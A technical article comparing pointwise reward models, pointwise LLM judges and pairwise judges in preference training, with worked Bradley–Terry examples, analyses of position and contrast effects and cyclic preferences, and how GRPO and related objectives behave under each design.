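# Scoring Responses Alone or Side by Side: Pointwise Reward Models, Pairwise Judges and Context Independence

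## How reward models and comparative judges score a response

Preference training is a family of methods that use comparisons to shape how a language model behaves. People or other AI models compare responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from those labels to score new responses. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to write responses that score higher. When the labels come from people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

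A pointwise reward model reads a prompt and one response and returns a score. A pairwise judge reads the prompt and two responses together and returns a verdict on which is better. The other response, called the comparator, can therefore affect how a pairwise judge values a response, but not how a pointwise model does.

### The training loop

OpenAI, for example, built the InstructGPT models from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote example responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine model responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on those rankings, which covered 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model, called the policy, answered 31,000 prompts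 without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores. Developers can repeat the last two stages with new comparisons of the improved policy's responses.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recommends asking people which of two responses is better, because the grades they give are inconsistent. Comparisons are less noisy than grades, but the InstructGPT contractors still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Comparisons are also expensive to collect from people, and many developers now have a language model make them.

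Two algorithms for the last stage appear throughout this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of responses that received more reward than a separately trained value function predicted, and lowers the probability of those that received less. It also clips each update, because an unconstrained objective would change the policy too much in one step (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

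*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each response's training signal is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

GRPO therefore compares responses by arithmetic on their finished scores, so it can use a reward model that reads one response at a time. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, the reward model scored each of the 64 responses in a group separately.

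### The scalar reward head

The usual pointwise reward model is a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model's last layer gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Engineers replace that layer with a scalar reward head, a small linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text, usually taken at the final token, into one number. The reward model takes the prompt followed by the response and outputs that number without an explanation.

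Human labels contain preferences, though, and no numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952, supplies the link. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, the model assumes that each item *i* has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge prefers *i* to *j* with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ can be any number, gives the form that reward modelers use:

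$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Only the difference counts, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability as scores of 102 and 101. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set a zero point before they used the rewards, and they chose the average score of the contractors' own example responses. The formula also limits a scalar head to preferences that fit a single ordering of the responses.

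To train the head, developers take pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ to a prompt $x$, and minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. If the chosen response leads by 1, the loss is about 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is about 1.31, and training moves the weights so that the chosen response scores higher relative to the rejected one.

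Although this loss is pairwise, the reward model reads each response separately. The training code that Lambert prints runs the model once on the prompt with the chosen response and once on the prompt with the rejected response, then subtracts one score from the other. In the InstructGPT procedure, nine ranked responses yield 36 comparisons, but the reward model needs only nine passes because each response's score is reused in every comparison that involves it. A judge that read the responses in pairs would need 36 passes.

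"Pairwise" can describe a model's training data or what the model reads when scoring. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) classifies reward models separately by how they learn and how they score. Under that scheme, a reward model with a scalar head is trained on pairs but scores one response at a time. It can still be used to compare two responses. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI judges, has a reward model score each response independently and counts the higher-scoring response as the model's preference.

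### The pairwise judge

A pairwise judge receives a single text containing judging instructions, the prompt, and both responses, usually labeled A and B. The form of its output varies.

In the simplest version, the judge returns a single token, A or B. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the training loss as $-\log \pi_\phi(w = l \mid s)$, where $s$ is the whole input, $w$ is the token the judge generates and $l$ is the label that matches the human preference. This is ordinary next-token prediction with the human verdict as the correct token. The main formal difference from the Bradley–Terry loss is that this loss contains no score for either response.

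Developers can also read the probability that the judge assigns to each label, which gives a graded answer instead of a single choice. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) covers this method and another in which the judge writes out its reasoning before choosing a label. One type of judge in *Think-RM* (2025) returns a whole number from −3 to 3, excluding zero, to show the direction and strength of its preference.

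A pairwise judge does not need special training either. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) prompted existing models such as GPT-4 to compare two answers, explain the comparison briefly, and finish with a letter for A, B or a tie.

PPO and GRPO need a numerical reward for each response, so anyone who trains a policy with a pairwise judge has to convert the judge's verdicts into scores, for instance by using the probability that a sampled response beats another response from the same policy.

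### The pointwise LLM judge

A pointwise LLM judge reads one response alone, as a reward model with a scalar head does, but generates text, as a pairwise judge can. The judge in *IRPM* (2026) takes a prompt and a response, writes a critique, and then writes a score. Because the judge samples its text, the same response can get a different score on the next run, so the method treats each score as a random draw. A scalar head would give one fixed value.

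Jian and colleagues call absolute grades costly and prone to noise, so they train such a judge on preference pairs instead. The judge grades the chosen and rejected responses separately, several times each. It earns a reward for each grade of the chosen response that is above the rejected response's average, and for each grade of the rejected response that is below the chosen response's average. The pair is again needed only in training. The finished judge reads one response, and its scores can be used directly in GRPO, which is how *CE-RM* (2026) tests a judge of this kind.

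| Design | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward head | Prompt and one response | One number |
| Pointwise LLM judge | Prompt and one response | Written critique, then a score |
| Pairwise judge | Prompt and two responses | A label, a probability, or reasoning followed by a verdict |

The middle row matters for interpreting experiments because most published studies compare a scalar head with a pairwise judge. These differ in two ways, since the judge can reason in writing and also receives both responses. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained one of each from the same small language model on the same preference data, and the pairwise judge ranked responses significantly better on two benchmarks. But the data included human-written rationales, from which the judge could learn to reason in writing and the scalar head could not. The gain may come from this reasoning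 or from having both responses as input. A pointwise LLM judge with the same training would help to separate these explanations, but the study's comparison did not include one.

### Information or error

Suppose a renter views two apartments in one afternoon and rates each out of ten.

A response's score has *context independence* if it does not depend on the comparator or on anything else the judge receives alongside the response. An apartment hunter's ratings have this property if she gives the first apartment the same 6 whatever else she visits that day. A *position effect* is a change of verdict caused purely by the order of the responses, as when she prefers whichever apartment she sees first. A *contrast effect* is a change in how the judge values a response caused by the quality or style of the comparator, as when she gives the same plain apartment a 7 next to a damp basement and a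 5 next to a sunlit loft.

A scalar head is context independent by construction, because the function $r(x, y)$ does not take a comparator as input. The comparators in its training pairs helped set its weights, but they do not affect scoring after training. A pointwise LLM judge is also context independent, apart from the randomness of sampling. A pairwise judge has no such guarantee. Zheng and colleagues show a case in which GPT-4 preferred an answer by GPT-3.5 to one by Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, when the GPT-3.5 answer came first, and reversed its preference when they swapped the two. They suspect the cause is the training data or these models' left-to-right processing of text, which lets the model read the second response in light of the first but not the reverse.

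Position effects are errors, because presentation order carries no information about quality, and they are fairly easy to detect. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a study of reward models for image generation, points out that when a judge's preference changes with the order, the pair still contributes exactly 50% to accuracy averaged over both orders, because one of the two contradictory verdicts must match the label. Used as a training reward, the same judgments would push the policy in opposite directions on the same pair.

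Contrast effects are harder to classify, and swapping the order does not remove them, because the comparator is the same in both orders. If the second apartment the renter sees is quiet, she may realize that the first was noisy and mark it down, having learned something true about it. If she marks the first down only because the second had a better view, she has learned nothing about the first, and her new rating is a mistake on a scale meant to rate each apartment on its merits. In both cases, an observer sees only that the comparator changed and the rating moved, and cannot tell from this whether the comparator gave her information or caused an error.

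Zheng and colleagues give evidence both for and against showing a judge two answers at once. They argue that grading a single answer may miss subtle differences between two particular answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes. But they also found an elementary math problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately but misjudged when grading other models' answers, because those answers misled it. They then had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten math questions, with each pair shown in both orders. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. With a reference solution added to its input, it did so in 3. Whether the extra text helped the judge thus depended on whether the text was correct. Ten questions is a very small sample, however, and telling the judge to reason step by step,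 without a reference solution, also cut the failures to 6.

A score that does not depend on the comparator can still be biased. A scalar head can favor long responses or a polished style regardless of the comparator, if the people who labeled its training pairs tended to pick them. Jian and colleagues write that scalar reward models often capture superficial correlations in place of genuine preferences. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes length bias as pervasive among process reward models, which score a solution step by step, and cites a method that adds an explicit length penalty to correct it. Swapping the comparator will never expose this kind of bias, because the score stays the same, so finding it requires changing the response itself.

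## What each design can and cannot represent

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so a scalar reward head can represent only the preferences that such differences can produce. A pairwise judge doesn't have this limit, so it can represent more kinds of preference but can also make more kinds of error.

### What a single score forces

The log-odds, or logit, of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It equals 0 at 50%, about 1 at 73% and about 2 at 88%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to B is the score difference $r_A - r_B$.

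Swapping the two responses only reverses the sign of the difference between their scores. The probabilities of preferring A to B and B to A therefore always sum to 1, and a scalar head cannot have a position effect.

With three responses, the differences add up, because $(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) = r_A - r_C$. In terms of probabilities,

$$\operatorname{logit} P(A \succ C) = \operatorname{logit} P(A \succ B) + \operatorname{logit} P(B \succ C).$$

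Under this additivity condition, two comparisons determine the third. Conversely, if a full set of preferences is symmetric and additive, some set of scores reproduces it exactly. One such set gives one response a score of 0 and every other response its log-odds against that one.

Additivity implies transitivity, because the sum of two positive margins is positive. It is also stricter, because if A beats B and B beats C, a scalar model must predict that A beats C by a larger margin than either.

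Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The model predicts that A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C 88% of the time. Suppose people who compare A with C prefer A only 60% of the time. Their preferences are still transitive, because A still beats C. But the three log-odds are 1, 1 and 0.41, and no set of scores can produce all three.

The least-squares scores have two equal gaps $g$. Minimizing $2(1-g)^2 + (0.41-2g)^2$ gives $g = 1.41/3$, or about 0.47.

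| Pair | Observed rate | Observed log-odds | Scalar fit | Remainder | Rate under the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.47 | +0.53 | 0.62 |
| B over C | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.47 | +0.53 | 0.62 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.72 |

The remainder is 0.53 in every pair, favoring A over B, B over C, and C over A, as in rock-paper-scissors. The score gaps are large enough here that the preferences themselves don't form a cycle. If people had preferred A to C only 30% of the time, the gaps would shrink to about 0.05, the remainder would grow to 0.95, and the preferences would form a cycle.

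The logistic curve is a modeling choice, so a small departure from additivity may only mean that another curve fits better. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) lists several alternatives, including the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the normal curve. If A beats B and B beats C at a rate of 0.73 each, that model predicts a rate of 0.89 for A over C, while the logistic curve predicts 0.88. But every increasing curve puts A over C above 0.73, so no such curve can explain a rate of 0.60.

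When preferences are not additive, the scores also depend on which pairs are in the training data, and this can change which response scores higher. If people compared only A with C and B with C, the fit would put A 0.41 above C and B 1.00 above C. It would therefore rank B above A, although A wins 73% of their direct comparisons.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove that when every pair is equally represented, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that in effect ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. In the example, A wins 67% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and C wins 33%. The scalar model keeps this average strength but loses which response beats which.

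### Splitting a pairwise judge's log-odds

Let $s(A,B)$ be the log-odds that a pairwise judge prefers A when A comes first and B second. Nothing in the judge's design ties this number to $s(B,A)$ or to its verdicts on other pairs. For any set of responses, though, the log-odds split into three parts:

$$s(A,B) = \underbrace{r_A - r_B}_{\text{score difference}} + \underbrace{c(A,B)}_{\text{cyclic part}} + \underbrace{o(A,B)}_{\text{order part}}.$$

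The order part stays the same when the responses swap places, so $o(A,B) = o(B,A)$. The cyclic part changes sign, and for each response it sums to zero over all comparators. The order part is half the sum of $s(A,B)$ and $s(B,A)$. Half their difference contains the other two parts, which a least-squares fit of scores separates.

The method comes from statistics. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) divides comparison data into a global ranking, local cycles among three options, and longer cycles. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) uses a similar split into linear and cyclic components. Xu and colleagues added the order part for data where position matters, such as home advantage in sports. Their full version has two more terms, one for disagreement among several judges and one for the longer cycles. Both are zero when a single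 judge compares every pair.

A numerical example of the parts is a judge with the preferences in the table above, plus a constant 0.5 in favor of whichever response comes first.

| Pair | Log-odds, first-named response first | Log-odds, first-named response second | Mean log-odds, as a probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.720 |
| B over C | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.720 |
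| A over C | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.600 | 0.594 |

The order part is the same in all three pairs, but it reverses the verdict only for A and C, where the underlying preference is weakest. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a study of language models that rank texts, similarly finds that position bias shows up mostly on close pairs.

Published measures of inconsistency do not always separate order effects from cycles. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has judges compare six answers to a question in both orders, then counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change to leave a consistent ranking with ties. As written, the formula counts both orders of each pair, so every verdict that flips with the order adds at least one change. On hard questions, the human judges' verdicts needed 6.5 changes per question, about 5 of them because of such flips.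 A high count is therefore not, on its own, evidence of cycles.

### What swap averaging restores

Swap averaging judges a pair in both orders and averages the results. If the judge outputs log-odds, averaging them removes the order part exactly. In the example, this recovers 1, 1 and 0.41, the values before the bias was added. The cyclic remainder of 0.53 is unchanged because both orders contain it.

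Most methods average probabilities instead. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) replaces a judge's probability $J(a,b)$ with

$$\tilde{J}(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(J(a,b) + 1 - J(b,a)\big),$$

which guarantees that $\tilde{J}(a,b)$ and $\tilde{J}(b,a)$ sum to 1. For A and B, the two orders give probabilities of 0.818 and 0.622, with a mean of 0.720. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.731. The gap arises because the logistic curve flattens toward its ends, so the bias adds less probability in the favorable order than it takes away in the other. Averaged this way, the cyclic remainder falls slightly, from 0.53 to 0.50.

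The gap is small here because the bias is small. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived how the gap grows with the bias. They define a judge's sensitivity as how much its log-odds rise per unit of difference in quality, and $D$ as the probability that it picks the first of two equally good responses minus the probability that it picks the second. Near equal quality, averaging the probabilities from the two orders multiplies the sensitivity by $1 - D^2$. A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has $D = 0.8$, so it keeps only 36% of its sensitivity. Averaging makes the judge treat both positions equally, but it also leaves its probabilities close to 50%.

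Liu and colleagues checked this on real judges by estimating each judge's position effect on one set of prompts and its sensitivity on another. Among 15 judges, the loss of sensitivity from ignoring position matched the formula closely, with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios. In swap-averaged data, the estimated sensitivity of the judge Llama-4-Scout was only 54% of the estimate from a model with a position term. An analyst who weights judges by sensitivity could therefore discard a judge that tells good responses from bad quite well but has a strong position effect.

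Averaging a judge's probabilities over the two presentation orders can create a cyclic part where none existed. For example, a judge might have perfectly additive preferences, with log-odds of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, plus a log-odds bias of 2 toward the response shown first. The averaged probabilities, converted back to log-odds, are 0.45, 0.45 and 1.05. The first two sum to 0.90 rather than 1.05, and this gap of 0.15 produces a small false cyclic part of 0.05 for each of the three pairs.

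Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders also hides why the result is uncertain. A judge that gives A a 95% chance when A comes first and a 5% chance when A comes second averages to 50%, as does a judge that gives A a 50% chance in both orders. *SCOPE* (2026) uses the average to measure a judge's uncertainty, so it treats the two cases alike. That is reasonable for deciding whether to trust a verdict, but fixing the judge requires the separate result for each order.

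### Four designs, from one number to joint input

Designs for comparing responses form a ladder, and each step permits something that the step below rules out.

| Design | Can express cycles | Can depend on order | Reads each response alone | Model passes to compare nine responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of scalar scores | No | No | Yes | 9 |
| General Preference Model | Yes | No | Yes | 9 |
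| Joint input, both orders averaged | Yes | No | No | 72 |
| Joint input, one order | Yes | Yes | No | 36 |

The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, shows that a model can represent cycles without reading two responses together. It reads each response separately, as a scalar head does, but returns a vector of $2k$ numbers instead of one number. The vector consists of $k$ pairs of coordinates $(a, b)$. To compare response $i$ with response $j$, the model cross-multiplies their coordinates within each pair and adds up the results:

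$$s(i \succ j) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_{i,l}\,b_{j,l} - b_{i,l}\,a_{j,l}\big).$$

The weights $\lambda_l(x)$ depend only on the prompt $x$, so the model can give more weight to one pair of coordinates for a coding question and to another for a poem. A logistic function turns $s$ into a probability. Swapping $i$ and $j$ reverses the sign of every term, so the model cannot represent a position effect.

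A single pair of coordinates with a weight of 1 can fit the worked example, up to rounding. If every response has a second coordinate of 1, the formula reduces to $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Subtracting 1 from the scores of 2, 1 and 0 gives the vectors $(1, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ for A, B and C. Reducing the second coordinate of A and C to 0.2 gives log-odds of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C. No scalar scores could express these preferences.

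Zhang and colleagues prove that enough coordinates can reproduce any symmetric table of preferences. In their proof, each response's vector stores its results against every other response, so the vector grows with the number of responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model with a fixed number of coordinates has limits. Training scales every vector to length 1, so with one pair of coordinates each response is a point on a circle and beats only the points in the half circle on one side of it. Three responses that form a cycle never fit in one half circle, so no fourth response can beat all three. More coordinates make room for a fourth, but for any fixed number of coordinates, some cycle leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. This matters in practice because a prompt can have one correct answer and several wrong ones whose ranking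 depends on style and may be cyclic.

Huang and colleagues add an ordinary score difference to the General Preference Model's formula so that a response with a high enough score beats all the others, even if there are cycles among those others.

### How much the extra freedom helps

To test whether the General Preference Model can learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates responses separately on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They changed the criterion from pair to pair within a set of three responses so that the preferences formed a loop. For example, they might rank A over B for honesty and B over C for helpfulness. They made four datasets of 216 to 363 examples and trained both kinds of model from Gemma-2B, a small open language model.

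The General Preference Model predicted every preference correctly in all four datasets, while the scalar model got 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. No set of scores can match more than two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the scalar model could get at most about 67%, and three of its four results come close. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the scalar model to random guessing therefore understates its performance. The test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so the experiment shows that the General Preference Model can store cycles but is weaker evidence that it can predict them among new responses.

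On ordinary preference data, the General Preference Model improved scores more with the smaller of two base models. Zhang and colleagues trained on about 80,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer. The General Preference Model raised the average score from 74.85% to 82.29% with Gemma-2B, and from 90.56% to 91.90% with the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

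These gains cannot come from representing cycles, because each test item contains one good response and one bad one, and scalar scores can order any single pair. The gains may come from the extra coordinates making training easier, or from the weights that depend on the prompt. The training setups also differed, since the researchers tuned a scaling constant in the loss for their own model.

Huang and colleagues later compared the designs on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark in which a model picks the best of four responses. Built on Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model scored 70.10%, the General Preference Model 70.08%, and their own hybrid 70.95%. The hybrid's lead is hard to tell from chance, because removing a constraint that the design was supposed to need raised a larger variant's score to 71.25%.

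Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B against each kind of reward model and had GPT-4-turbo compare the results with its own answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. After three rounds with the smaller reward models, the General Preference Model gave a higher win rate, 48.3% against 44.2%. But the responses were also 20% longer, and the win rate corrected for length was lower, 37.7% against 42.2%. The additional freedom may have let the reward model value thorough answers, as the researchers suggest, or it may have let it favor longer answers more strongly.

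*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result with the same kind of reward model. The method achieved a length-corrected win rate of 56.5%, against 41.9% for GRPO with a scalar reward, and produced shorter responses. It also normalizes each pair of coordinates separately during training and reduces the weight of any pair that starts to dominate. The comparison with the scalar baseline changes the reward model and these training steps together, so it does not show how much the representation contributes.

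A joint-input judge can use B to detect properties of A that it would miss when reading A alone, which none of these models can do. The General Preference Model computes its vector for A before using B, so B can change how much A's known properties count but cannot add new ones. The model would miss the noise that the renter noticed only after visiting a quiet apartment, unless it had detected that noise from the first apartment alone. A joint-input judge keeps this ability when its results are averaged over both orders. The last step on the ladder, joint input in one order, adds only position effects, and its one advantage is that it takes half as much compute.

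### Why fit cannot separate preference from error

The cyclic part could be a real feature of what people want, which a good reward model should keep, or a contrast effect, which it should discard. The data in the worked example fit either explanation.

Suppose response A is the longest and most complete, B is in the middle, and C is the shortest and least complete. Readers ignore small differences in length, so they choose the more complete response 73% of the time when they compare A with B or B with C. The extra time needed to read A instead of C does matter to them, so they choose A only 60% of the time. The strength of their genuine preference for the more complete response therefore depends on which two responses they compare.

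Suppose instead that scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit the readers' own standard, but C has a very confident tone. Beside C, the careful caveats in A look like hesitation, which lowers A's log-odds of being chosen over C by about 1.6. B is unaffected because it has no caveats. Readers again choose A over C 60% of the time, but here that rate is too low by their own standard.

The two cases have the same numbers, so any model that fits one set of preferences fits the other equally well. A better fit from a more flexible model shows that the labels depart from additivity, but not whether the departure is worth learning. Choosing a scalar model does not avoid the problem. In the second case, the correct gaps are 1 and 1, but the scalar fit gives 0.47 and 0.47 because it spreads the mistake about A and C over all three pairs.

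Differences among people can also create a cyclic part. If one third of the raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Every rater is consistent, but the group has no favorite. Nash learning from human feedback addresses this situation by treating training as a game between two policies.

Kim and colleagues point out that pairwise rates also do not reveal the mix of rankings among raters. If half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. No rater puts B first in the first case, but half do in the second.

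Researchers have interpreted the same pattern in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues created cycles by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, and they treat the result as a preference that a reward model should represent. Feng and colleagues call such switching situational preference and regard it as a fault in the judge. When they had judges write out their own criteria before comparing answers, inconsistency between orders fell by 16.1% and violations of a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. This suggests that some of the inconsistency was error, since stating a standard should not remove a preference that the judge would stand by. *Pair Difficulty Matters* found that larger models in a family generally produce fewer cycles, which also suggests that some cycles are errors, though it adds that size is an unreliable guide to a judge's quality. Neither result shows how much of the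 remaining inconsistency reflects genuine preference.

Scores can also be ambiguous when judges favor responses from models of their own family. Liu and colleagues describe a case with two families in which the data cannot separate this favoritism from quality, because raising one family's scores and adjusting each judge's favoritism to match leaves every predicted verdict the same.

An experimenter can isolate the effect of order by swapping the responses, since order should not matter. To separate a contrast effect from a real preference, the experimenter similarly has to change something and know in advance whether that change should matter. In the second case above, rewriting C in a neutral tone with the same content would raise A's share from 60% to 88%. In the first case, that rewrite would leave A's share at 60%, but shortening A without losing content would raise it.

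## What a policy is trained to maximise under each design

The same preferences can push a policy toward different behavior, depending on the objective that developers build from them.

Suppose a policy can respond to a prompt with a short answer (A), a detailed answer (B), or a question back to the user (C). People prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. The table gives the probability that the response in each row beats the one in each column. Each response ties with itself.

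| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

### Four objectives

Let $\pi$ be the policy and $P(y \succ y')$ the probability that the judge prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for a given prompt. With a pointwise reward model, the policy maximizes its expected score:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)].$$

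With a pairwise judge, developers can fix a reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ for each prompt and have the policy maximize its chance of beating it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[P(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})].$$

They can also sample a group of $G$ responses from the policy and give each one a win-rate reward, which is its average chance of beating the others:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j).$$

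Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a policy that no other policy can beat:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a response sampled from $\pi$ beats one sampled from $\pi'$.

Under each design, developers usually subtract a penalty, $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$, from the objective. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the policy $\pi$ have moved from those of the starting model $\mu$, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty.

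### Expected score

In the example, A, B and C get equal Bradley–Terry scores because each beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin. Every policy therefore has the same expected score, even one that always gives the same response. With the scores tied, the penalty keeps the policy at the starting model's mix of responses.

A small change in the data can upset this balance. If people prefer A to B 72% of the time instead of 70%, A's score rises about 0.03 above C's and B's falls about 0.03 below it. Without a penalty, the best policy now always answers A, although people prefer C to A 70% of the time. With a penalty, the best policy gives each response in proportion to $\mu(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$. If $\tau$ is 0.05 and the starting model gives the three responses equally often, the trained policy gives A 52% of the time, C 30% and B 18%.

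*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with three groups of people who have different preferences. A slight change in the groups' sizes switches the best policy under a scalar reward from always giving one response to always giving another.

### Win probability against a fixed reference answer

With C as the reference answer, A wins 30% of the time, B wins 70% and C ties, so the policy learns to answer B every time. With B as the reference, it learns to answer A. Pairwise-RL, covered later, trains against a fixed reference answer.

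With a scalar head, changing the reference answer cannot change which of two responses gets the higher reward, because $\sigma(r(y) - r_{\text{ref}})$ always rises with $r(y)$. But it can change the size of the gap. Against a reference with a score of 0, responses with scores of 2 and 1 win 88% and 73% of the time. Against a reference with a score of −5, both win more than 99% of the time, so their rewards barely differ. A pairwise judge has the same problem when the reference answer is very weak.

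### Win rate within a group

GRPO turns the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ into training signals called advantages:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} r_j, \qquad \sigma_r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j}(r_j-\bar r)^2}.$$

*FairJudge* (2026) uses this form. The update raises the probability of every token in a response if the response's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The formula would divide by zero if all the rewards were equal, so *Range-GRPO* (2026) sets the advantages to 0 in that case.

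Each response's advantage therefore depends on the rest of its group, even with a scalar head. Suppose the scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier worked example. In the group A, B, C, C, response B is above average and has an advantage of +0.30. In the group A, A, B, C, it is below average and has an advantage of −0.30. But A has a higher advantage than B in any group that contains both.

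In the cyclic example, the group can also change the order. The table gives each response's win rate, with its GRPO advantage in parentheses.

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, C | 0.43 (−1.41) | 0.57 (+1.41) | 0.50 (0) |
| A, B, B, C | 0.57 (+1.41) | 0.50 (0) | 0.43 (−1.41) |

Response A is the worst in one group and the best in the other, although the judge's verdict on every pair is the same. Because each group is sampled from the policy, the responses the policy already gives most often determine which response the next update favors.

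The reversal does not require a cycle. In the earlier non-additive example, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% and A beats C 60%. In a group of A, B and six copies of C, A's win rate is 62% and B's is 66%. Joint-input judges and the General Preference Model can both produce such reversals.

A scalar model could also reverse the order if developers kept refitting it. Munos and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons of a policy's own responses gives each response its true win rate against that policy. The fitted scores put B above A if the policy gives A, B and C in the proportions 1:1:2, but A above B if the proportions are 1:2:1. In practice, developers use a fitted scalar model for many updates, so its scores reflect an older mix of responses. Munos and colleagues conclude that a scalar model needs retraining after each round of data collection,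 whereas developers can keep a pairwise judge and add new data to it. They acknowledge that with limited data, the judge also depends on its training data.

Win rates also don't measure the group's overall quality. Each of the $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons awards one win in total, so the average win rate is always one half. Eight responses that all cite an invented source average 0.5, as do eight excellent ones. A scalar head could give the bad group lower scores, but GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes that information from its update too. Developers monitoring training would still see the low scores, and PPO could use some of the information because its baseline is a prediction learned from many prompts.

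Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small differences look large. In a group of four, scores of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages as scores of 10, 0, 0 and 0. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an illusory advantage in *Pref-GRPO*, a study of image generators. They argue that win rates avoid it by spreading rewards more widely between 0 and 1, but the division cancels any difference in spread. If a judge that always names a winner compares eight equally good responses and picks at random, the win rates have a standard deviation of about 0.19, and GRPO scales up this noise just as it would a real difference. Win rates can help only if the judge orders similar responses more accurately than the scores do. *Range-GRPO* builds on a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so close rewards lead to small updates.

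### How many judge calls each objective needs

The cost of comparing every pair rises with the square of the group size.

| Reward | Calls for $G$ responses | Calls for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each response | $G$ | 8 |
| Fixed reference answer, one order | $G$ | 8 |
| Fixed reference answer, both orders | $2G$ | 16 |
| All pairs, one order | $G(G-1)/2$ | 28 |
| All pairs, both orders | $G(G-1)$ | 56 |

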